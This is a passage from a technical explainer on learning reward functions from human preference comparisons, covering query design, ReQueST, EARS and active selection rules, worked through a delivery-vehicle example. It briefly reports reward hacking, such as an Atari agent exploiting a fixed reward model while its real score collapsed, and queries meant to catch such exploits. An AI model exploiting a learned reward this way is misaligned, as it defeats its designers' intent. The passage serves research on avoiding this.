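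The two parts trade off against each other, because options that differ a lot usually have an obvious winner. The ideal pair differs a lot in its features but hardly at all in its overall value. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies this formula to reward models for language models, concludes that good comparisons have to cover varied features without being trivial.

The table shows four queries about the delivery vehicle, with the answers that its true utility implies.

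| Query | Difference in deliveries, collisions, minutes | Split of answers | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed fast trip or completed cautious trip | 0, 0, −10 | 73–27 | 0.197 |
| Delivery after 100 minutes or no trip at all | 1, 0, 100 | 50–50 | 0.25 |
| The same trip without or with a collision | 0, −1, 0 | 100–0 | practically 0 |
| One collision or 10,000 lost minutes | 0, 1, −10,000 | 50–50 | 0.25 |

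The first query is good for estimating the weight on minutes but provides no information about the weight on collisions. For minutes, a hundred answers provide information of 100 × 0.197 × 10² = 1,970, so the standard error is about 0.02 on a weight of −0.1.

The third query is only about collisions, but its answers show little about how bad they are. The first few answers push the collision weight below zero. Once the weight reaches −10, the model predicts 99.995% agreement, and moving it to −1000 would lower the loss by less than 0.00005 per answer.

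Footage of real crashes would be even less useful. A crashed vehicle doesn't deliver its parcel, so a model that already rewards deliveries and short trips correctly predicts, with 99.99% confidence, that people prefer a fast, completed trip to a crash, even if its collision weight is zero.

The fourth query measures the collision penalty. The choice is easier to imagine over many trips: would you rather have one collision in 1,000 trips, or have each of those trips take ten minutes longer? If the answers split evenly, a collision is as bad as 10,000 extra minutes of travel. This gives only the ratio of the two weights, and the first query supplies the value of a minute.

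The choice of queries carries straight through to what the vehicle does. Suppose the designer adds one kind of query at a time, and the collision weight stops at −10 after the third:

| Queries asked so far | Learned reward | Best policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or cautious trip | −0.1 × minutes | Stay parked | 5.99 |
| Also late delivery or no trip | 10 × deliveries − 0.1 × minutes | Fast route | 8.08 |
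| Also with or without a collision | The same, − 10 × collisions | Fast route | 8.08 |
| Also collision or lost minutes | The same, but − 1000 × collisions | Cautious route | 0 |

After the third kind of query, the learned reward predicts every answer about as well as the true utility would, but the vehicle still crashes on 1% of its trips. If the options never differ in some feature, that feature keeps its starting weight, which is zero here. This has the same effect as the designer forgetting to include the feature in a handwritten reward.

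A language model's reward has the same limitation on a larger scale. Each answer constrains only one combination of weights, so a reward with 4,096 weights needs at least 4,096 sufficiently different comparisons before the answers constrain every weight. In practice, the fitting method settles whatever the answers leave undetermined, using an assumption that may be sensible but doesn't come from the annotators. For example, it may keep weights close to zero unless the answers support larger values.

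One limit of the formula is that it describes how precisely answers measure a weight near its true value. A query with an obvious answer can still help a learner whose estimate is far from that value. Suppose people must choose between one collision and a two-minute delay on each of the 1,000 trips, where the delays lose 200 points in total. People who put the penalty for a collision at 1,000 points will easily choose the delays. Their answer rules out penalties far below 200, including all those for which the fast route would be best, so the designer doesn't need to find the exact number.

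Such a query is useful only if the reward functions that fit the earlier answers disagree about it. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) give no value to a pair that all of these functions would rank the same way.

The other limit is people's precision. Taken literally, the model implies that 95% of answers would correctly rank a loss of 1,000 points above a loss of 1,003, which is hard to believe. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the difference in utility by a factor for the annotator's attention and shows that the most an answer can reveal falls with the square of that factor, so with half the attention, it takes four times as many answers to learn the same amount.

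With a factor of 0.01, a hundred answers to the fourth query would still be enough to estimate the collision penalty to within about 20 points, if the value of a minute is known. One of these answers would be as informative as about 5,500 answers to the third query. So asking about trade-offs still has an advantage when answers are quite noisy, provided that people understand the question.

### What the questioner has to decide

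*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning from preferences as a problem of statistical design before it is one of optimisation. Someone has to make at least five decisions before there is anything to optimise:

- *Which behaviours to show.* If no trip in the candidate pool crosses the pedestrian square, no answer can count against crossing it.
- *Which pairs to ask about.* Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, which on some tasks worked worse than choosing at random.
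- *What form the question takes.* Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. A clip of one or two seconds can't show a delay of ten minutes, let alone 1,000 trips, so the trade-off that fixes the collision penalty has to be put in words or numbers. The annotator could also pick the best of several options. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) derives the Fisher information for that case, which depends on how widely the options' features spread around their average, weighted by each option's chance of being chosen.
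- *Whom to ask.* A passenger and a resident of the square may disagree about the shortcut. Anyone who hires annotators also has to tell them what counts as better, as the guide for Hopper did.
- *When to stop.* A larger number of answers is no help if the queries all vary the same thing, as with the fast and cautious trips.

These decisions are easier to overlook than a missing term in a formula. A reader of the written reward can see that it doesn't mention pedestrians, but noticing the same gap in a learned reward requires going through the queries to see what they had in common.

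### Whether to learn the reward or write it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the fullest early case for learning the reward. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what users want accurately enough. People can work out each other's intentions, and machine learning handles other fuzzy concepts well, such as the difference between a cat and a dog in a picture. Some intentions may have no precise formulation, in which case learning is the only option.

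The second assumption is that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding such a route can take extremely long with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a "yes" that comes without an explanation may be as hard as working out the answer.

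The second assumption is a good reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations, but a weaker reason to learn a reward instead of writing one. Someone who writes a reward for Go doesn't have to play well either, because a point for winning is enough. The argument against writing the reward has to come from the first assumption. It is strongest where people can recognise quality but can't list what it consists of, which is much more true of a natural-looking walk or a tactful reply than of a parcel delivery.

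Learning a reward also has advantages over training a policy directly on feedback. Users don't have to judge everything the agent does, or work out which of its actions led to a good result. Developers can check the reward model and the policy separately for faults, and can later train a more capable agent on the same reward.

But Leike and colleagues don't promise that the approach will work. They say its greatest weakness may be that agents can exploit the reward model, and they cite an Atari experiment in which an agent trained on a fixed reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its real score collapsed.

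Knox and colleagues are more sceptical. Traditional methods learn only the weights, so someone still has to choose the features. Neural networks could avoid this, but there is no obvious way to evaluate the reward they learn without already knowing the true utility. Knox and colleagues consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable for driving.

The objection about evaluation also applies to written rewards, because nobody knows the true utility there either. However, people can read a written reward. Anyone who sees a penalty of 0.00002 points for wrecking a car can tell that something is wrong, but they couldn't spot a similar mistake by reading a list of 4,096 weights.

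Knox and colleagues add that their checks for written rewards also work on learned ones. The reward in the third row of the last table, for example, has a collision weight of −10. Under it, a completed fast trip scores 8, a crash −11 and staying parked 0. Driving therefore has a higher expected score than parking as long as fewer than 8/19, or 42%, of trips end in a crash, a flaw that the answers had not revealed.

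In his lecture, Knox sketches how a designer could write a reward function carefully. The designer picks the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, and aims for a return that people can interpret. For example, if the reward is −1 per step until the goal is reached, the return is the negative of the travel time. If the reward is 1 for a win, the expected return is the probability of winning.

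The evidence on whether people can do this is mixed. In Booth and colleagues' study, about half of the practitioners got a toy task wrong. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise preferred to specify goals but could specify and interpret rewards just as well. This is encouraging, though it doesn't show that they were good at either.

The next step in Knox's sketch is to tune the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as the designer does. The designer has to compare outcomes to do this, so a reward written by hand is also partly learned from answers. Shi and Knox's method finds the weights from such comparisons, and each answer cuts the remaining range of weights roughly in half. If the collision penalty is the only unknown and lies between 0 and 10,000, ten answers narrow it to a range about 10 points wide. But the method treats every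 answer as final, so one careless answer can exclude the true weight, and later answers can't restore it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate more of the process. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of features and a plausible range for each. An algorithm then makes up trips by drawing values from these ranges and asks for comparisons between trips that differ in at most two features. Nobody has to drive the trips, so the questions can safely include collisions.

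The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving. The learned rewards matched the true ones much better than rewards written directly by a language model, even when the model was given a very detailed description of the true reward. They also did at least as well as methods that learn from real trajectories.

This combination looks better than either pure approach for a task like the delivery vehicle, where the outcomes are easy to name but the exchange rates between them are not. It is less suited to the backflip, because someone would first have to define a good one. The comparisons in these tests came from the known reward function or a language model, not from people. Some of the invented trajectories may be physically impossible, and a person might not be able to picture those, although a program can rank them easily.

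## Choosing which behaviours to ask about

A selection rule scores each query in a pool of candidates, and the annotator gets the query with the highest score. If a behaviour is missing from the pool, the annotator won't be asked about it, however good the rule is.

### A pool without crashes

Suppose the delivery vehicle always drives the cautious route, and the designer uses 200 of its trips as the candidate pool. The vehicle crashes on 0.1% of trips, so the chance that the pool contains no crash is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. The vehicle would need about 3,000 trips, or 1,500 hours of driving, for a 95% chance of recording at least one crash.

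Now suppose the designer fits five reward models to answers about crash-free trips, and each model starts with a different random collision weight. No pair differs in collisions, so these weights never move. With enough answers, all five models learn the right weights for deliveries and minutes and predict people's answers equally well. The random starting value then decides what the vehicle does:

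| Collision weight | Best of the three policies | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| +300 | Fast route | 8.08 |
| −40 | Fast route | 8.08 |
| −600 | Cautious route | 0 |
| −2,500 | Cautious route | 0 |
| −9,000 | Stay parked | 5.99 |

Looking for pairs on which the models disagree doesn't help, because they agree on every pair in the pool.

Two imagined comparisons are enough to determine the route, without any real crashes. The first is the choice from the previous section between one collision and a two-minute delay on each of 1,000 trips. People choose the delays, which rules out collision rewards of +300 and −40. The second comparison increases the delay to 50 minutes per trip, for a total penalty of 5,000 points. People now choose the collision, which rules out −9,000. The vehicle takes the cautious route under both remaining models.

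### Behaviour that has already happened

The easiest behaviours to ask about are trajectories from the current policy, because the agent produces them during training anyway. They also show what the current reward model leads to, including any ways the agent has found to exploit it. But they don't show exploits the agent will find later, and the agent has to carry out a dangerous behaviour before anyone can judge it.

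For language models, developers can widen the pool by collecting responses to the same prompt from several models. This takes more computing, but the responses differ more in quality and style than repeated responses from one model. The pool will still lack any mistake that none of these models makes, such as a trick that appears only in a later, more heavily trained model.

Stored data are the obvious choice where experiments are dangerous, as in intensive care. The limitation is that they contain only what somebody has already done. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this matters. When the queries come from stored trajectories, their upper bound on regret includes a term roughly proportional to

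C / √N

where N is the number of answers and C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. If C is ten times as large, it takes a hundred times as many answers to get the same guarantee. If the data miss the best policy altogether, C can be infinite, and then no number of answers gives a guarantee.

Their alternative, Sim-OPRL, uses the stored data to train a simulator and asks about simulated trajectories:

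1. For each reward function that still fits the answers, find the policy that does best in the simulator.
2. Among these policies, pick the two whose trajectories the reward functions disagree about most.
3. Simulate a trajectory from each and ask which is better.

The queries now concern policies that might be best, so C drops out of this term. A similar factor remains in the part of the bound that comes from the simulator's errors.

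Pace and colleagues counted how many answers were needed to learn a policy that scored within 20 points of the best one on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking about simulated trajectories reduced the number from 71 to 50 for a simulated running robot and from 642 to 225 for simulated sepsis treatment. A method that could try out policies in the environment itself needed 36 and 75 answers, respectively.

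A poor simulator makes each answer less useful. If the total loss is limited to 20 points, a simulator whose errors account for 5 leaves 15 for errors in the reward model, while one whose errors account for 15 leaves only 5. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the points left, so the worse simulator requires about nine times as many.

The quality of the stored behaviour also affects how hard the reward is to learn. In a small test task, learning generally required more answers when the data came from bad policies, but data from a perfect policy also made learning hard because the trajectories were too similar.

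Sim-OPRL is designed to avoid situations in which its simulator is uncertain. This is sensible when the aim is a good policy that stays close to familiar behaviour. But if the stored trips contain no crashes, the method is unlikely to produce questions about crashes.

### ReQueST: asking about danger before the agent meets it

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) took the opposite approach. Its method, ReQueST, deliberately generates hypothetical examples of dangerous behaviour.

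It uses two models trained on recorded behaviour. A generative model produces plausible starting situations, and a dynamics model predicts what happens after each action. Together they give every trajectory τ a probability p(τ), which is low if the trajectory looks unrealistic. ReQueST then searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the trajectory serves a particular aim, and λ sets how much realism counts. There are four aims:

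- *High uncertainty.* Several reward networks disagree about the trajectory, so a person's judgement is likely to change them.
- *High predicted reward.* If the person says that the behaviour is not good after all, they have caught a case of reward hacking before the agent could act on it.
- *Low predicted reward.* This adds examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary behaviour.
- *Novelty.* The trajectory differs from those already judged, which helps early on, when the networks' uncertainty is a poor guide.

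In each round, ReQueST generates one trajectory per aim. The user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the networks learn to predict the labels. The reward for a step is the average of three fixed values, weighted by the predicted chance of each label. If good steps are worth 1, neutral ones 0 and unsafe ones −10, a step with a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores −1. When the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent uses it and the dynamics model to plan its actions.

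The researchers tested ReQueST on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, steering to a goal on a flat map, and a car racing game. A program with access to the true reward simulated the user. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as that of methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment.

ReQueST's advantage is clearest on the map. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, and a trap lay towards the upper right. In the test it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. The other methods produced no questions about the trap because their agents hardly ever went near it. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap.

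ReQueST also corrected a mistake about the goal. The first reward model had learned that positions further up and to the right were better, so it wrongly predicted high rewards beyond the goal as well. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward found these positions, and the user labelled them neutral.

These tests strongly favoured ReQueST, however. The researchers had designed the map so that methods limited to training behaviour would struggle. They also wrote the dynamics model by hand and set λ to zero, so ReQueST could query any point on the map. In the digit task, training used only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, but the researchers had trained the generative model on all ten. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods on these two tasks, and sometimes did worse. Asking about hypothetical behaviour is useful mainly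 when the agent will later face situations that are rare in training.

The racing game is more convincing evidence because training and testing used the same starting conditions, and ReQueST still did better. The other methods rarely showed the car leaving the road. Of the four aims, low predicted reward mattered most here, as results were worst without it. But the images were harder to generate. Even with a large λ, ReQueST produced incomprehensible clips, so the researchers started each clip from a real image and required the rest to follow the dynamics model.

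### ReQueST with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to provide data for the dynamics model. Scoring 700 imagined clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment.

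The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring.

The researchers then removed every exploration run that contained a fall and repeated the procedure. The agent was about as safe as before, although its dynamics model had been trained without any examples of falls. This worked because contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so the clips didn't have to show a fall.

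Some dangers come without such a warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor; the cup is safe until the robot lets go. They suggest recording minor accidents, such as dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the model generalises.

A pool can also lack good behaviour. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and only about 10 showed the agent eating an apple. With the three simple labels of the original ReQueST, those few clips were almost the only evidence of the task, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves worked better because they also gave credit for approaching an apple.

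### Describing outcomes instead of showing them

A simulator is unnecessary if people can judge a description of the behaviour. EARS, the method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues from the previous section, works this way. It converts the single-step range of each feature its language models propose into a range for the whole trajectory. For example, the pandemic task has 192 steps, so a feature between 0 and 1 per step gets a range from 0 to 192. A yes-or-no event, such as a failure, stays at 0 or 1.

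EARS then draws each feature's value at random from its range. The researchers limited each pair to two differing features because they expected such pairs to be easier for people to judge. The imagined comparisons between collisions and delays have this form.

The three test environments came from Pan and colleagues' experiment, and each had two true rewards. A coefficient developed by Muslimani and colleagues measured how well a learned reward matched the true one, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

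In one test, a language model saw the code and wrote a very detailed description of the true reward. Another language model received this description and either wrote a reward function directly or answered EARS's comparisons.

| Task | What the true reward covers | Written directly | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Illness, restrictions, stability, political cost | −0.14 | 0.32 |
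| Pandemic | The same without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Health risk and dose | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Costs of insulin and low blood sugar | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway | Speed, safe distances, smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway | Average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The detailed description often made little difference to the reward that the language model wrote directly. For the first insulin reward, the score was 0.21 with the description and 0.16 without any, a difference well within the margin of error. For the first pandemic reward, the score was close to zero either way. But for the second insulin reward, the description raised the score from −0.20 to 0.84.

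A likely reason is that the second insulin reward is a simple sum, which a description can convey almost completely. The first reward's description mentions a nonlinear penalty for unhealthy blood sugar but doesn't give the formula, so the language model had to invent one. With the same description, it could still pick the better of two outcomes.

Writing the reward directly sometimes worked better than EARS. When the researchers replaced the detailed description with one that a careful person might plausibly write, EARS scored −0.03 on the first highway reward, compared with 0.27 for the reward written directly.

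The researchers also had a program answer the questions using the true reward, with some random errors. After 2,000 such answers, the scores on the four pandemic and insulin rewards were between 0.71 and 0.94. The first pandemic reward reached 0.73, compared with 0.32 in the table, which suggests that the language model's answers caused much of the low score there.

EARS depends heavily on its short list of features. When the researchers instead drew imagined outcomes from the simulator's raw variables (312 in the pandemic task), the score for the second pandemic reward fell from 0.94 to −0.05. They attribute the drop to the selection rule, which kept choosing pairs that differed in irrelevant variables because the candidate reward functions also differed on those variables.

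EARS often needed fewer answers than methods that learned from real trajectories, but this doesn't show that imagined outcomes are more informative. Those methods fitted neural networks to the raw variables, while EARS fitted a few weights to selected features.

A pool of descriptions can also have gaps. If nobody lists "crossings of the pedestrian square" as a feature, no description will mention them. However, a short list of features is easier to check for gaps than thousands of recorded trips.

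### Whether people can judge what never happened

The main objection to asking about imagined behaviour is that people may give unreliable answers about implausible scenarios. Neither the original ReQueST experiments nor the EARS tests can show whether they do, because no people answered the questions.

The best evidence comes from the apple task, where contractors scored simulated clips. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to give a score of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening, the same score as for looking at a bare wall. Rahtz and colleagues report that the poor images made the feedback worse, but they didn't measure by how much, and judging distances consistently is hard even with clear images. The answers were still good enough for the agent to learn to collect apples and avoid the edge.

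A clear clip can also mislead annotators. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of a simulated run that reaches its goal in 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. Annotators asked which run does the task better may choose the faster one, which would reward an error in the simulator. *RENEW* instead asks them which run is more physically realistic and uses their answers to correct the simulator.

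Descriptions avoid blurry images, but people may fill in details the designer didn't intend. If the vehicle in an imagined trip has a collision and still arrives on time, a reader may reasonably assume that it only scraped a bollard. The reader's answer then reflects the penalty for a scrape, but the reward model applies that penalty to every collision.

People may need to experience some outcomes, not just read a description, before they can judge them. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where the same setting affects each wearer differently. The wearer has to try a setting to find out its effect, which the researchers assume takes about two minutes per query. The most informative comparison may also be impossible to arrange if no setting produces the required outcome for that person.

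The method therefore learns what each setting does to the wearer while also learning which results the wearer prefers. It chooses settings that should make later comparisons more informative. With 30 simulated users, it learned preferences from fewer trials than methods based only on how much the next answer would reveal. No real wearers have tested it yet.

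## Selecting questions within a budget

A pool can contain thousands of questions, but people will answer only a few of them. The selection rule has to pick those whose answers are most useful, which requires a definition of "useful".

Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle knows how many points a delivery and a minute are worth and has narrowed the collision penalty to 30, 100, 300 or 1000 points, all equally likely. In each query, people choose between one collision and k extra minutes on the road, with a penalty of 0.1 points per minute.

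- With k = 100, the delay costs 10 points. People choose the delay under all four penalties, so the designer learns nothing.
- With k = 500, the delay costs 50 points. People choose the collision if the penalty is 30 and the delay otherwise.
- With k = 2000, the delay costs 200 points. People choose the collision if the penalty is 30 or 100, and the delay if it is 300 or 1000.

Information theory measures the difference between these questions in bits. If one of two possible answers has probability p, the uncertainty about the answer, called its entropy, is

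H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. If people never make mistakes, an answer provides as many bits as its entropy. The three questions therefore provide 0 bits, H(0.25) = 0.81 bits and 1 bit.

If 10% of answers are wrong, H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of the uncertainty about the answer is noise. The question with k = 2000 then provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. With k = 500, people choose the collision with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the question provides H(0.3) − 0.47 = 0.41 bits.

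The best route changes from the fast one to the cautious one at a penalty of about 102, so the fast route is best at penalties of 30 and 100 and the cautious route is best at 300 and 1000. A correct answer to the question with k = 2000 is therefore enough to determine which route the vehicle should take.

If 10% of answers are wrong, one answer may not be enough. If someone chooses the collision, there is a 10% chance that the penalty is 300 or 1000. The average penalty is then 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 650 = 123.5, which is still above 102, so the vehicle should stay on the cautious route. If a second person independently gives the same answer, the average falls to about 72, and the fast route becomes better.

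### Volume removal

One way to score a question is by how many of the remaining possibilities its answer would rule out. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, brought this idea, called volume removal, to reward learning. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the rule as

maximise min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

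Here w is a possible set of weights, P(A | w) is the chance that a person with those weights answers A, and E is the average over the weights still plausible, each counted by its probability. If the person answers A, weights that made A unlikely lose most of their probability. The worst case for each question is that the person gives the answer that removes less probability. The rule picks the question that removes the most probability in that case.

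The rule has a flaw in that a question showing the same trip twice always gets the highest possible score. P(A | w) and P(B | w) add up to 1, so the two averages do too, and the smaller one can't exceed 0.5. When the trips are identical, people pick either one with probability 0.5 whatever their weights are, so the question reaches this maximum. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Asking Easy Questions*. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other question first.

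The table compares volume removal with the information an answer provides, assuming 10% wrong answers.

| Question | Volume removed in the worst case | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| k = 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| k = 500 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| k = 2000 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Two identical trips | 0.5 | 0 |

Questions with almost identical options cause the same problem. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could give one.

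### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain:

H( E[P(A | w)] ) − E[ H(P(A | w)) ]

The first term measures how uncertain the answer is to someone who doesn't know the weights. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, because the person answering is unsure or makes mistakes. The best questions have answers that are hard to predict but easy to give. For two identical trips, both terms are 1 and the information gain is zero. For speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the two terms are nearly equal, so this rule also avoids pairs that are too similar to judge.

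To calculate the averages, the algorithm draws a sample of plausible weights. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

Picking the best question at each step may not produce the best sequence, but the loss is limited. If the pool is finite, this rule obtains at least a share 1 − ε of the information in the best possible sequence when the budget allows ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Obtaining 90% of the information therefore takes at most about 2.3 times as many questions.

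Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

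The rule can also determine when to stop asking questions. The algorithm subtracts the effort of answering each question, expressed in bits, from its information gain, and stops when no question has a positive result. If the effort is set at 0.45 bits for each answer about the collision penalty, the question with k = 2000 is worth asking and the one with k = 500 is not. The designer still has to decide how many bits to assign to a minute of someone's time.

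Information gain relies on a model of how people choose, usually Bradley–Terry, which predicts that a choice is easy whenever the options are far apart in value. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points and differs from the penalty for 2,000 minutes of delay by 800 points, the model predicts that people will easily choose between them, but real people may find it hard to weigh the two at all. Selecting questions by information gain therefore avoids difficult questions only if the model predicts that they are difficult.

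### Asking several questions at once

Choosing each question after the previous answer can leave people waiting while the computer updates its estimates, so designers often prefer to send out a batch, especially if several people can answer at once. But the highest-scoring questions tend to be similar. In the collision example, k = 1900, k = 2000 and k = 2100 each provide 1 bit if people make no mistakes, but they all separate the same two penalties from the other two, so together they provide only 1 bit. Asking about k = 500, k = 2000 and k = 5000 would provide 2 bits, enough to identify the penalty exactly.

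Bıyık and Sadigh suggest several ways to make a batch more varied. One starts with more high-scoring questions than the batch can hold, then repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar questions until the rest fit.

### Disagreement between reward models

It is easy to draw plausible values for three weights, but much harder for a neural network with thousands or millions of them. A common shortcut is to train several networks on the same answers and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues had each network predict the answer to a large number of candidate pairs and asked about those with the highest variance:

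variance = average of (pₘ − p̄)²

Here pₘ is the chance that network m gives to answer A, and p̄ is the average over all the networks.

If we treat the four collision penalties as four networks and keep the 10% error rate, the variance of their predictions is 0 for k = 100, 0.12 for k = 500 and 0.16 for k = 2000. It is also 0 for two identical trips, because all four networks predict 50–50. Ranking questions by this variance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by information gain in this example.

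The method works less well when the networks' disagreement doesn't reflect what is unknown. Networks can agree because they all lack the same information, as the five models in the previous section did when no trip in the pool had a crash. They can also disagree because of chance differences in training that don't affect the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation.

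### D-optimal design

Statisticians have a different tradition, called optimal experimental design, which uses the Fisher information introduced earlier. Let F be the total Fisher information from the questions asked so far. D-optimal design picks the next question to make the determinant of F as large as possible. The larger the determinant, the smaller the region of weights that remain plausible. A new question multiplies it by

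1 + p(1 − p) ΔxᵀF⁻¹Δx

where Δx is the difference between the two options' features and p is the predicted chance of one of the answers. The expression ΔxᵀF⁻¹Δx is large if the options differ in ways that earlier questions haven't covered. If people have already compared many trips that differ in length, another such pair adds little, and a pair that differs in collisions scores higher.

A related rule, G-optimal design, tries to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about any pair in the pool.

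Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both rules measure only how uncertain an estimate is, not whether the uncertainty matters. Suppose trip A is estimated to be better than trip B by 4 points, plus or minus 3, and trip C better than trip D by 0.5 points, plus or minus 1.5. The estimate for A and B is less certain, but A is better anywhere in its range. Either C or D could be better, so a question about them would be more useful for learning which trip is better.

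### Cutting planes

Shi and Knox use each answer to discard all the weights that contradict it, which cuts the space of possible weights with a flat surface. They choose each cut to pass through the middle of the remaining region. One choice of middle is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its distances to all the walls, which keeps it well away from every earlier cut. The algorithm then invents two trips that would score equally if the weights at the centre were correct. The cut depends only on the direction of the difference between the trips, so the designer can enlarge or shrink the difference until the amounts are meaningful to the person answering.

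The number of questions grows in proportion to

n log κ, with κ = nR/ε

where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the region at the start and ε is the precision the designer wants. For three weights and R/ε = 1,000, using logarithms to base 2, this is 3 × log₂ 3,000, or about 35 questions, up to a constant factor. Ten times the precision adds only about 10 more. No method that asks yes-or-no questions can do much better, because an answer can't provide more than 1 bit.

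One wrong answer can still exclude the true weights for good. If 10% of answers are wrong, the chance of 35 correct answers in a row is only 2.5%. The method never asks the same thing twice, so the answers can't contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but a contradiction would be a useful sign of a mistake. They report no experiments, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. The method currently seems best suited to a few weights and a careful person who can check their answers.

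### Asking only what affects the decision

All these rules select questions to learn about the reward, but the designer needs the reward only to find a good policy. Suppose people never make mistakes and choose the delay in the question with k = 2000. The penalty must then be 300 or 1000. A rule based on information gain would next select the question with k = 5000, whose answer provides another full bit. But the cautious route is best under either penalty, so the answer wouldn't change what the vehicle does.

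In 2021 David Lindner and colleagues proposed a rule that avoids such questions, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. It has two steps:

1. Among the policies that could still be the best, find the two whose difference in return is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question whose answer provides the most information about that difference.

In the example, the only policy that could still be best is the cautious route, so there is nothing left to ask.

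Some mistakes lose more points than others, and information about the best policy does not account for this difference. With no answers, the vehicle would take the cautious route, since the average of the four penalties is 357.5. The regret of that choice is 0.65 points per trip if the penalty is 30, 0.02 if it is 100, and zero otherwise, so the average regret is 0.17 points. The last column of the table shows how much of this regret each question would remove if people answered without mistakes.

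| Question | Bits about the penalty | Bits about the best route | Regret avoided per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 500 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| k = 2000 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| k = 5000 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |

The questions with k = 500 and k = 5000 provide the same number of bits, but only the first is useful. Its answer can show that the penalty is 30, in which case the vehicle switches to the fast route. The answer to the second can show that the penalty is 1000, but then the vehicle takes the same route it would have taken without asking.

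Decision theorists call the figures in the last column the expected value of information. Christiano and colleagues say that questions should ideally be chosen on this basis, but leave doing so to future work. This value is hard to calculate for a large reward model because the algorithm has to work out what the agent would do after every possible answer.

Rules that focus on the decision also leave the designer with a less complete reward. If roadworks close the cautious route, the vehicle needs the answer to the question it skipped. The fast route is worth 4.91 points if the penalty is 300, so the vehicle should take it, but −2.09 points if the penalty is 1000, in which case the vehicle should stay parked. A designer who expects the environment to change has good reason to learn more about the reward than the current decision requires.

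### Close calls or clear differences

Researchers who select questions for language models disagree on which pairs of responses to ask about. Zhao and Jun favour nearly tied pairs whose order is uncertain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other.

Zhao and Jun score a pair by

D − |estimated difference|

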